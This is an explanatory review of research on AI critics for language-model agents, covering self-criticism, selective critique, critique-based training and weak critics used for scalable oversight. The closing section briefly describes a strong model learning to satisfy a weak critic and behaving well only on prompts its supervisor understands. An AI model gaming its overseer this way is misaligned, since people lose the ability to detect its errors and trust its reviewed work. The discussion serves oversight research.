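*Opera* (Mei, Hu et al., 2026) compares self-criticism with outside critics on programming agents. The system reviews an agent's work every few steps, and also when the agent repeats itself, hits an error or claims to have finished. The critic can stay silent or write a note about one problem, which must include evidence, a correction and a test of whether the problem is solved. A second call to the same critic model audits the note before the agent sees it. The note stays open until there is evidence that the agent has solved the problem.

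The researchers tested four agents on three sets of tasks. Each agent worked without a critic and with each of three critics: itself, a Claude model and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. DeepSWE, the hardest set for most of the agents, has 113 long programming tasks.

On DeepSWE, self-criticism raised the success rates of Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash by 6.2 points each, at least as much as Claude's criticism did. Criticism from GPT-5.6 Sol raised Qwen3.8-27B's rate by 8.9 points, 2.7 more than self-criticism. That difference is about three tasks, which is less than the typical variation between runs. For these two agents, most of the gain came from the reviewing procedure rather than from a stronger reviewer.

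The weakest agent, Qwen3.5-9B, solved nothing on DeepSWE with any critic. On the other two sets of tasks, using GPT-5.6 Sol as the critic raised its success rate by at least 12.4 points, while self-criticism added at most 2.7. Mei and colleagues conclude that a competent agent can criticise itself, a struggling one benefits from a stronger critic, and an agent that never gets near a solution benefits from neither.

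The audits mattered about as much as the choice of critic. These are Qwen3.8-27B's success rates with and without them:

| | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SWE-Bench Pro | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 65.9% | 75.3% | 32.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, without audits | 68.5% | 78.3% | 36.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with audits | 73.8% | 79.3% | 41.3% |

On DeepSWE, the agent gained more from its own audited criticism (6.2 points) than from GPT-5.6 Sol's unaudited criticism (4.5 points). The difference is too small to be conclusive, but it suggests that a designer should try adding a second check on the critiques before paying for a stronger critic.

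Stronger agents solved more of the tasks they had previously failed, but also failed more of the tasks they would otherwise have solved. The researchers suggest that stronger agents act on feedback more readily. If so, a false alarm harms a strong agent more than a weak one. One would expect the opposite if weak models simply deferred to strong critics.

The comparisons leave out two of the four fair tests. The researchers did not compare self-criticism with using the same amount of extra computation for more attempts, and they did not report how GPT-5.6 Sol would have done as the agent. The results for the open models suggest that a designer who can run the larger one would gain far more by replacing the small agent than by giving it an expensive critic. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol's criticism raised Qwen3.5-9B from about 24% to 36%, while Qwen3.8-27B scored 65.9% with no critic.

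### A critic consulted only when the agent is unsure

A designer can also save money by calling the critic less often. In *Selective Critique for Cost-Aware LLM Agents in Long-Horizon Decision Making* (Park, Im and Kwon, 2026), agents choose from a list of allowed actions at each step, and the system uses the agent's probabilities for those actions to decide whether to call a critic.

The rule combines two signs of doubt. One is entropy, a measure of how widely the agent spreads its probability over the actions. The researchers scale it from 0 (all on one action) to 1 (equal shares). The other is a near-tie between the top two actions, which adds 1 to the score:

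S = scaled entropy + (1 if the top two actions are nearly tied, otherwise 0)

The system calls the critic when S exceeds a threshold. With four possible actions, probabilities of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 give a scaled entropy of about 0.86 and a tie, so S is about 1.86. Probabilities of 0.94, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.02 give a scaled entropy of about 0.21 and no tie, so S is about 0.21. The researchers tried thresholds from 0.30 to 0.45, and with any of them the system would call the critic in the first case but not in the second.

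The researchers did most of their analysis on ALFWorld, a set of 134 simulated household tasks, with Qwen2.5 models. After every ten successes, they retrained the agent on the actions from its successful episodes.

| Set-up | Tasks completed | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| 7B agent, no critic or retraining | 24.6% | 55,000 |
| 7B agent, critic at every step | 62.0% | 282,000 |
| 7B agent, critic only when unsure | 78.3% | 56,000 |

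(Here 7B means 7 billion parameters. The critic was the same 7B model with a different prompt.)

Criticizing only selected steps used 80% fewer tokens than criticizing every step, and the agent completed more tasks. Criticism at every step seems to have interfered with good decisions, as false alarms do in a self-correction loop. Retraining alone doesn't explain the result, since an agent that learned from its successes without a critic completed only about 30% of the tasks.

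Park and colleagues then paired models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Without a critic, the three completed 21.6%, 25.4% and 77.2% of the tasks. A 7B agent with a 3B critic completed 76.9%, less than one task short of the unaided 14B agent. Using the 7B model as the critic instead added only 1.4 points, or about two tasks. As with Yang and colleagues' refiners, the size of the model doing the task mattered most.

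The smaller pair nearly matched the 14B model, but this is less impressive than it looks because the pair probably had extra training as well as a critic. The unaided 7B agent scored 25.4%, close to the score without retraining and below the score with it. It had therefore probably not been retrained on its successes, and the unaided 14B agent probably hadn't been either.

The system also directly carries out the action this "critic" suggests, so the critic makes the decision instead of advising on it. By design, this leaks the answer one step at a time. Yet the 3B critic was a poor solver on its own, so leaked expertise can't be the whole explanation. A different suggestion when the agent was unsure may have been enough to get it out of a dead end, and retraining could then preserve the successful route.

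GPT-4.1, the one much stronger model tested alone, completed 80.6% of the tasks using 32,000 tokens per task. The 7B agent with its selective critic completed 78.3% using 56,000. Before counting retraining, the small system is cheaper only if its tokens cost less than about 57% as much as GPT-4.1's. That is likely for a small open model, but the saving comes entirely from the lower price per token.

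### Critiques or demonstrations as training data

The same choice arises when a strong model helps train a weaker one. The strong model can judge the weaker model's answers or write answers for it to imitate.

*A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) found that some of the apparent benefit of AI feedback came from an unequal comparison. Developers commonly trained a model in two stages. They first trained it to imitate answers written by a teacher model, often GPT-3.5. A stronger critic, often GPT-4, then chose the better of two answers to each prompt, and developers trained the model to favour the chosen answers. Scores rose after the second stage, but that was also the first stage to use the stronger model.

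The researchers compared three kinds of training on the same prompts:

- imitating GPT-3.5's answers;
- imitating GPT-3.5's answers on 10% of the prompts, then learning from GPT-4's choices on the rest;
- imitating GPT-4's answers on all the prompts.

The feedback raised most models' scores by more than 10 points over imitating GPT-3.5, but imitating GPT-4 did as well or better for every model tested. When GPT-4 supplied both the first-stage answers and the feedback, the feedback added little or nothing. Results were similar with Claude as the strong model. The test even favoured feedback, because the same model made the training choices and judged the final answers.

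A small simulation by Sharma and colleagues shows why feedback might fall short. It had 100 possible answers of different quality, with the teacher's answers typically around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Choosing between pairs of the student's answers improved the student, but few of those answers were as good as the teacher's. Imitating the teacher gave better results, even though the judge of the pairs was perfect. Filters in a self-correction loop have the same limit, because they can only select answers that have already been written.

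GPT-4 gave only choices as feedback, though, and an explanation carries more information. In *Critique Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Yue and Chen (2025) trained models to write critiques of other models' flawed answers, then tested how well the trained models solved problems. GPT-4o wrote the critiques used for training, so this is another case of a strong critic helping a weaker model.

These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, averaged over six sets of maths problems. Each kind of training used about 50,000 examples:

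| What the model learned to write | Average score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 37.8 |
| The original answers, many of them wrong | 35.1 |
| Original answers that GPT-4o had judged correct | 40.4 |
| GPT-4o's own answers | 50.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini's critiques | 52.0 |
| GPT-4o's critiques | 57.1 |

Training on GPT-4o's critiques improved the model more than training on GPT-4o's answers, and the same was true for the two other models the researchers trained. A critique may include a corrected solution, and this leakage could contribute to the improvement, but it can't easily explain the advantage over training on GPT-4o's solutions. Longer training texts don't seem to explain the advantage either, because a model trained on shorter critiques still scored 55.2.

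The critic's strength also mattered, since replacing GPT-4o with the weaker GPT-4o-mini lowered the score by about 5 points. GPT-4o-mini's critiques were still more useful than GPT-4o's answers, but only by 1.6 points, and two of the six problem sets are short competition papers on which a few lucky answers can change the score.

These results don't contradict those of Sharma and colleagues, who compared answers with choices on general instructions. Wang and colleagues compared answers with written explanations, mostly on mathematics. A strong model may be more useful for writing answers than for giving bare verdicts, and more useful still for writing explanations when the task has errors worth explaining.

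Mei and colleagues made a more direct comparison by using Qwen3.8-27B both ways. In one case, it solved 67 programming tasks itself, and Qwen3.5-9B learned from the records. In the other, Qwen3.5-9B worked on the same tasks while the larger model criticised it, then learned from its own successful attempts. The researchers tested the trained models without a critic:

| Training | New SWE-Bench Pro tasks | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
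|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7% | 23.6% |
| The larger model's solutions | 39.5% | 7.9% |
| Its own solutions, with the larger model as critic | 38.9% | 25.8% |

Imitation and criticism worked equally well on the kind of task used in training, but on a different kind, imitation severely damaged the small model's performance while criticism did no damage. Mei and colleagues think this is because the criticised attempts consist of actions the small model would take itself, so learning from them changes the model less. The criticised attempts also supplied more than twice as many training examples, though only about 20% more text to learn from. The researchers trained only one model this way. If the result holds more widely, a designer could pay for the strong critic only while collecting training data and then run the weaker model without it.

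## Who can be the critic when no stronger model exists?

The critic can be the same model, or a weaker one that makes up for its lower ability with training, better evidence or an easier task. Weaker critics have improved stronger models' answers in several experiments, but most of the gains were small, and the methods that train a critic rely on problems with known answers.

The most capable model at any time has no stronger model to review it. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines how to improve the best models' critiques "when stronger supervisors are no longer available". This problem is part of scalable oversight, the challenge of supervising AI systems on tasks that people find hard to evaluate.

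### A model as its own critic

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) gave an early and careful account of the problem. The researchers trained five OpenAI models of different ability to summarise one aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. In one example, the narrator of a story describes a quiet king who never gives orders, and finally names him "Minecraft Steve". The summary places the story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique points out that the setting is a video game.

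Each model learned to write and critique summaries together, so the critic had the same abilities as the generator. People rated larger models' critiques of their own summaries as helpful more often than smaller models' critiques. But the larger models' summaries were also harder to criticise. People found no fault with fewer than 15% of the weakest models' summaries and more than 30% of the best models'.

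Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI report in *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) that scale improved critique-writing more than summary-writing. As models grew, their ability to criticise increased faster than the difficulty of criticising. The trend was less clear on four artificial tasks, such as adding six-digit numbers, and the researchers saw no strong reason to think it was fundamental.

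### The gaps between generating, judging and criticising

Saunders and colleagues measured generating, judging and criticising on one scale, using the quality of the answers that each produces:

- **Generating:** the model writes one answer.
- **Judging:** the model writes two answers and keeps the one that it scores as less likely to be flawed.
- **Criticising:** the model writes two answers and a critique of each. A person decides which criticisms are valid and how serious they are, and the answer with the less serious flaw wins.

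Suppose a single answer is right 60% of the time. A perfect judge choosing between two independent answers would be right 1 − 0.4² = 84% of the time. If the model's own verdicts raise accuracy to 75% and its critiques raise it to 70%, judging beats generating by 15 points and criticising beats it by 10. The five-point gap between judging and criticising represents information that affects the model's verdicts but is missing from its critiques.

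The model's verdicts did better than its critiques on the summaries and on logic puzzles, but worse on addition and reading comprehension. On the summaries, the gap stayed about the same size from the smallest model to the largest. Larger models therefore showed no general tendency to get better at explaining the flaws they could detect.

The researchers suggest that models have relevant knowledge that they "cannot or do not articulate as critiques". A less worrying explanation for part of the gap is that a model can base its verdict on a clue such as writing style, which may predict a poor summary without being a flaw anyone could point out.

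Critiques helped the larger models revise their summaries, but only when the models wrote several critiques and used the one they rated most helpful. Writing several revisions without a critique and keeping the best one seemed to work at least as well.

### A small critic trained for the role

Training can also make a smaller model a better critic than a larger one. For example, a trained critic with 8 billion parameters beat an untrained one with 120 billion. *RefCritic* trained critics with 14 billion parameters and tested one of them on larger models.

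The researchers first had a 32-billion-parameter model write example critiques, and kept about 10,000 with correct verdicts. Training a Qwen2.5 critic on these examples made its verdicts more accurate but hardly made its advice more useful. On problems from the 2025 AIME, the share of correct verdicts rose from 51.8% to 80.6%, while accuracy after revision rose only from 14.5% to 15.0%. The critic often reached the right verdict through faulty reasoning, and its advice was vague.

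The next stage used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many outputs and training favours the ones that earn a higher reward. The critic's reward had two parts:

reward = V + λR

V is 1 if the verdict is correct and 0 if it is wrong. R is the share of eight revisions that are correct, and it counts only when the critic has rejected a wrong answer. With λ = 1, a critic that rejects a wrong answer and gets six correct revisions earns 1 + 6/8 = 1.75. The researchers first set λ to 0 because producing the revisions takes a lot of compute, and later raised it to 1.

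After both stages, accuracy was 14.4% for first answers and 21.2% after revision. With the same amount of training but no reward for revisions, accuracy reached 19.6%, so rewarding useful advice added 1.6 points.

The critic was tested differently with QwQ, a larger model with 32 billion parameters. QwQ wrote 32 answers to each problem, the critic discarded those it judged wrong, and the most common remaining answer was chosen. The gain was 1.5%, compared with about 0.4% when QwQ judged its own answers. This shows that a smaller model can usefully check a larger one's answers, but not that its advice would help the larger model. The gain is also small, about half a problem on a 30-problem competition.

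*RefCritic* reports similar results for Qwen2.5-72B, but its critic may have been the stronger solver. The critic was built from a reasoning model that solved 49.1% of the AIME problems, while the ordinary Qwen2.5 model of the same size solved 14.4%. A larger model without reasoning training could easily score between the two.

### Training a critic without a stronger teacher

The 32-billion-parameter teacher is a problem if the aim is to do without stronger models. A developer could use its best model to teach a small critic, but the critic might also learn to miss the errors that the best model misses. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead took the first example critiques from a model the same size as the critic.

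The first reward gave the critic credit only when the revision was correct. This made the critic too cautious, so the loop turned fewer correct answers into wrong ones but did not fix many more wrong answers. Another reward gave 1 point for fixing a wrong answer and only 0.2 for keeping a correct one. This made the critic too aggressive, so the loop fixed more wrong answers but also turned more correct answers into wrong ones. Each reward made the critic better at judging one kind of answer, correct or wrong, and worse at judging the other.

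Their solution was to train the verdict first and the advice second:

stage 1 reward = V

stage 2 reward = A + 0.2V

Here A is 1 if the revised answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Keeping V in the second stage discourages the critic from raising A in ways that make its verdicts less accurate. Each stage also penalises the critic for moving too far from the version it started with.

The researchers tested the stages on competition-style maths problems, with 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models as critic and generator:

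| Critic | Verdicts correct | Accuracy after revision |
|---|---|---|
| None | not applicable | 36.9% |
| Trained only on example critiques | 66.5% | 44.2% |
| Examples and stage 1 | 78.7% | 45.9% |
| Examples and stage 2 | 79.7% | 47.6% |
| Examples and both stages | 82.8% | 48.6% |

Stage 1 improved verdicts by 12 points but final answers by less than two. When an answer key replaced the fully trained critic's verdicts, accuracy rose to 53.3%, so missed errors and false alarms were still lowering the loop's accuracy by nearly five points.

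The largest difference in model size in the paper was between a 7-billion-parameter critic and a 72-billion-parameter generator. The critic raised the generator's accuracy from 79.1% to 80.3% on 500 maths problems, a difference of about six problems. On TheoremQA, a set of questions about theorems in mathematics, engineering, physics and finance, accuracy rose from 21.4% to 23.5%. A critic trained only on examples added 0.1 points on the maths problems and 0.25 points on TheoremQA.

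Tang and colleagues removed the stronger teacher in another way, with a method called SCRIT. The critic sees a correct solution while it writes its training examples, but not when it is later used. Zhang and colleagues had trained small refiners with a similar trick. A Qwen model with 72 billion parameters produced the examples in four steps:

1. It read a correct solution from one of seven other models and noted the main ideas.
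2. It used those notes to check a different solution step by step, stopping at the first error.
3. It gave a verdict and wrote a corrected solution.
4. It checked the correction without the reference solution, and the researchers kept the critique only if the model found no errors.

The model tended to approve wrong steps when it didn't have the reference solution. When it did, about half of the 665,000 attempts passed the final check, ranging from 91.8% for school-level word problems to 27.1% for olympiad problems. The method also requires at least one correct solution to every problem, so the training data exclude any problem that all seven models got wrong, and those are the problems on which a leading model most needs a critic.

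Training with SCRIT raised the model's accuracy at correcting deliberately chosen wrong solutions from 39.7% to 50.0%. On solutions the original model had written, accuracy rose only from 61.7% to 62.9%. Nearly all of that gain came from one of the eight test sets, a collection of science and technology questions, while the average over the other seven rose by about 0.2 points. SCRIT therefore made the model a better critic in general, but added little when a leading model has to review its own work.

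### A weak critic that only points in a direction

*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* makes the critic's job easier, whereas training aims to make a weaker model good at a hard job. The critic only has to suggest a direction, such as noting that a condition is missing or that a boundary case needs checking, and the stronger model does the reasoning. This is easier than labelling an answer, which requires knowing the right one, or judging it, which requires recognising whether the whole answer is correct. The critic can overlook errors and still be useful, as long as it does not mislead.

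In the first experiments, neither model had any extra training. The weaker model criticised each answer and the stronger one revised it. On graduate-level science questions, a 3.8-billion-parameter critic raised a 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 50.5% to 52.0%. On a test of following precise instructions, the same critic raised the model's score from 61.6% to 72.1%.

The paper also counts how often at least one of several answers was right. Revised answers have an advantage in that comparison, because the stronger model works twice on each. The table gives it 16 turns on each problem in both columns:

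| Test | 16 answers, no critic | 8 answers, each revised after a weak critique |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science | 83.8% | 86.4% |
| Following instructions | 77.8% | 88.1% |
| Competition maths | 86.7% | 85.0% |

The weak critic still helps on the first two tests, but not on competition maths, which was tested with Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. These scores assume that someone can pick out the right answer, which a real system may be unable to do.

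The instruction test may exaggerate the value of the critiques. Even when the researchers reused the most harmful ones, 16 revised answers included a correct one 88.0% of the time, compared with 77.8% for 16 first answers. Much of the gain may therefore have come from reading the instructions a second time. The experiment didn't include the stronger model revising without a critique or criticising itself, so we can't tell how much the critiques helped.

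The training method aims to make the stronger model behave as if it had already received a good critique. It writes eight answers to each question, the weaker model criticises each one, and the stronger model revises them. A critique is kept for training only if the revised answer is correct and the critique is relevant and useful. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is then:

loss = average of KL(p without critique ‖ p with critique)

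Here p is the probability that the stronger model gives to each possible next token at each point in its original answer. KL is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. If a critique warns about a boundary case, the stronger model should give less probability to text that skips the case after reading the warning. Training brings the probabilities it gives without the critique closer to those it gives with it. The stronger model then writes new answers, and the weaker model criticises them.

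Average accuracy on the instruction test rose from 61.6% to a best score of 68.7%. On 121 science questions, it rose from 38.2% to 42.7% but fell back to 39.3% by the end of training. The paper reports the best score, which the researchers picked using the same questions that measured success, so the gain might be smaller on new questions.

### Evidence in place of ability

A critic may not need to reason better than the generator if it can look up whether a claim is true. *SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026) tested this on questions that require facts from several passages, such as where the director of a certain film was born.

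The generator answers one step at a time, and each step states a single relation between two things. For the film question, the first step might be (film, directed by, Maria Silva) and the second (Maria Silva, born in, Porto). After each step, a verifier with 8 billion parameters checks whether the passages support it. If they don't, the verifier names the type of error, explains it and suggests a correction, and the generator tries again. Checking each step stops a wrong director from leading to a wrong birthplace.

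For generators with 4 to 14 billion parameters, SAFE raised accuracy by an average of 8.8 percentage points over the best alternative. When the generators checked their own steps, average accuracy fell from 76.7% to 75.2%, and the largest generator lost more than five points.

Access to the evidence can't explain this difference by itself, because the generators had the same passages. The verifier had also been trained on thousands of correct chains of steps and on versions with errors inserted by gpt-oss-120B. So the researchers still used a stronger model, but only to prepare the training data.

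The conditions were also favourable. Every question came with the passages needed to answer it, mixed with irrelevant ones. The researchers had removed any question for which they couldn't find a complete chain of evidence, up to 14% of one data set. A verifier of this kind would have less evidence to use if a search had missed the key document.

### What each method needs

| Method | What makes up for ability | Largest gap tested (parameters) | Use of known answers |
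|---|---|---|---|
| *RefCritic* | Training on verdicts and revisions | Critic 14 billion, generator 72 billion | In training |
| *Critique-RL* | Training on verdicts, then revisions | Critic 7 billion, generator 72 billion | In training |
| SCRIT | Correct solutions shown during training | None, when the model reviewed its own work | In training |
| *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* | An easier task | Critic 1.7 billion, generator 8 billion | Only to train the generator |
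| SAFE | Supporting passages, and training to use them | Critic 8 billion, generator 14 billion | In training |

Four of the five methods need known answers to train the critic, although none of the critics needs the answer to the problem it is reviewing. People may be unable to mark answers to the tasks for which no stronger critic exists. For summaries, Xi and colleagues replaced the known answers with a reward model, a model trained to score quality. They rewarded the critic for giving scores similar to the reward model's and for revisions that the reward model preferred. This extends the method to tasks without a single right answer, but the critic then learns the reward model's mistakes.

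A developer can also train the critic on problems with known answers and use it on others. The TheoremQA result shows that this can fail. The critic had trained on different maths problems, and only 46.6% of its verdicts on the 72-billion-parameter model's answers were correct. Since 78.6% of the answers were wrong, rejecting every answer would have been more accurate. The published figures imply that the critic caught between 32% and 59% of the wrong answers, depending on how many correct ones it rejected.

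### Does a weak critic miss the errors that matter most?

A critic can have a good average score and still miss most of the serious errors. Suppose a strong model makes 90 minor errors and 10 serious ones, and a weak critic catches 80% of the minor errors but only 20% of the serious ones. It catches 74 of the 100 errors but misses eight of the ten serious ones. If a serious error does 20 times as much harm as a minor one, the errors it catches account for only 39% of the harm.

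One reason to expect this pattern is that the errors left in a strong model's work are often subtle, and a weak critic may lack the knowledge to recognise them. When Saunders and colleagues gave people AI critiques to help them review summaries, most of the extra flaws they found were minor. A strong model could also learn to satisfy the critic. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* cites earlier work in which strong models behaved well on prompts that a weak supervisor understood but remained misaligned on prompts it did not.

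That paper's main reply is that a critic doesn't have to find every error. This is a good reply if the aim is to raise average accuracy, since a vague hint may help the stronger model find an error that the critic missed. It is less convincing if the aim is oversight, because an error that neither model can detect will remain after the review, and the critic's approval may make people less likely to look for it.

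Another reply is that checking a criticism can be much easier than thinking of it. Saunders and colleagues had people write misleading summaries, each with a deliberate, hard-to-detect flaw. Other people found the intended flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time when they could read the model's critiques. The model didn't have to be reliable, because a person could dismiss its bad suggestions. But people still missed more than half of the flaws even with the critiques, and the researchers acknowledge that for some tasks no part of the evaluation is easier than the task itself.

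A weaker critic from another model family may also notice a mistake that the strongest model would repeat when reviewing its own work. Developers can test whether it notices serious mistakes by planting errors of known severity in good answers and recording the detection rate at each level. Planted errors can differ from real ones, though. Kwon and colleagues found that their first verifier still confused similar names and mishandled comparisons between numbers, so they added 848 training examples based on those failures. Developers can add such examples only for failures that someone has recognised.
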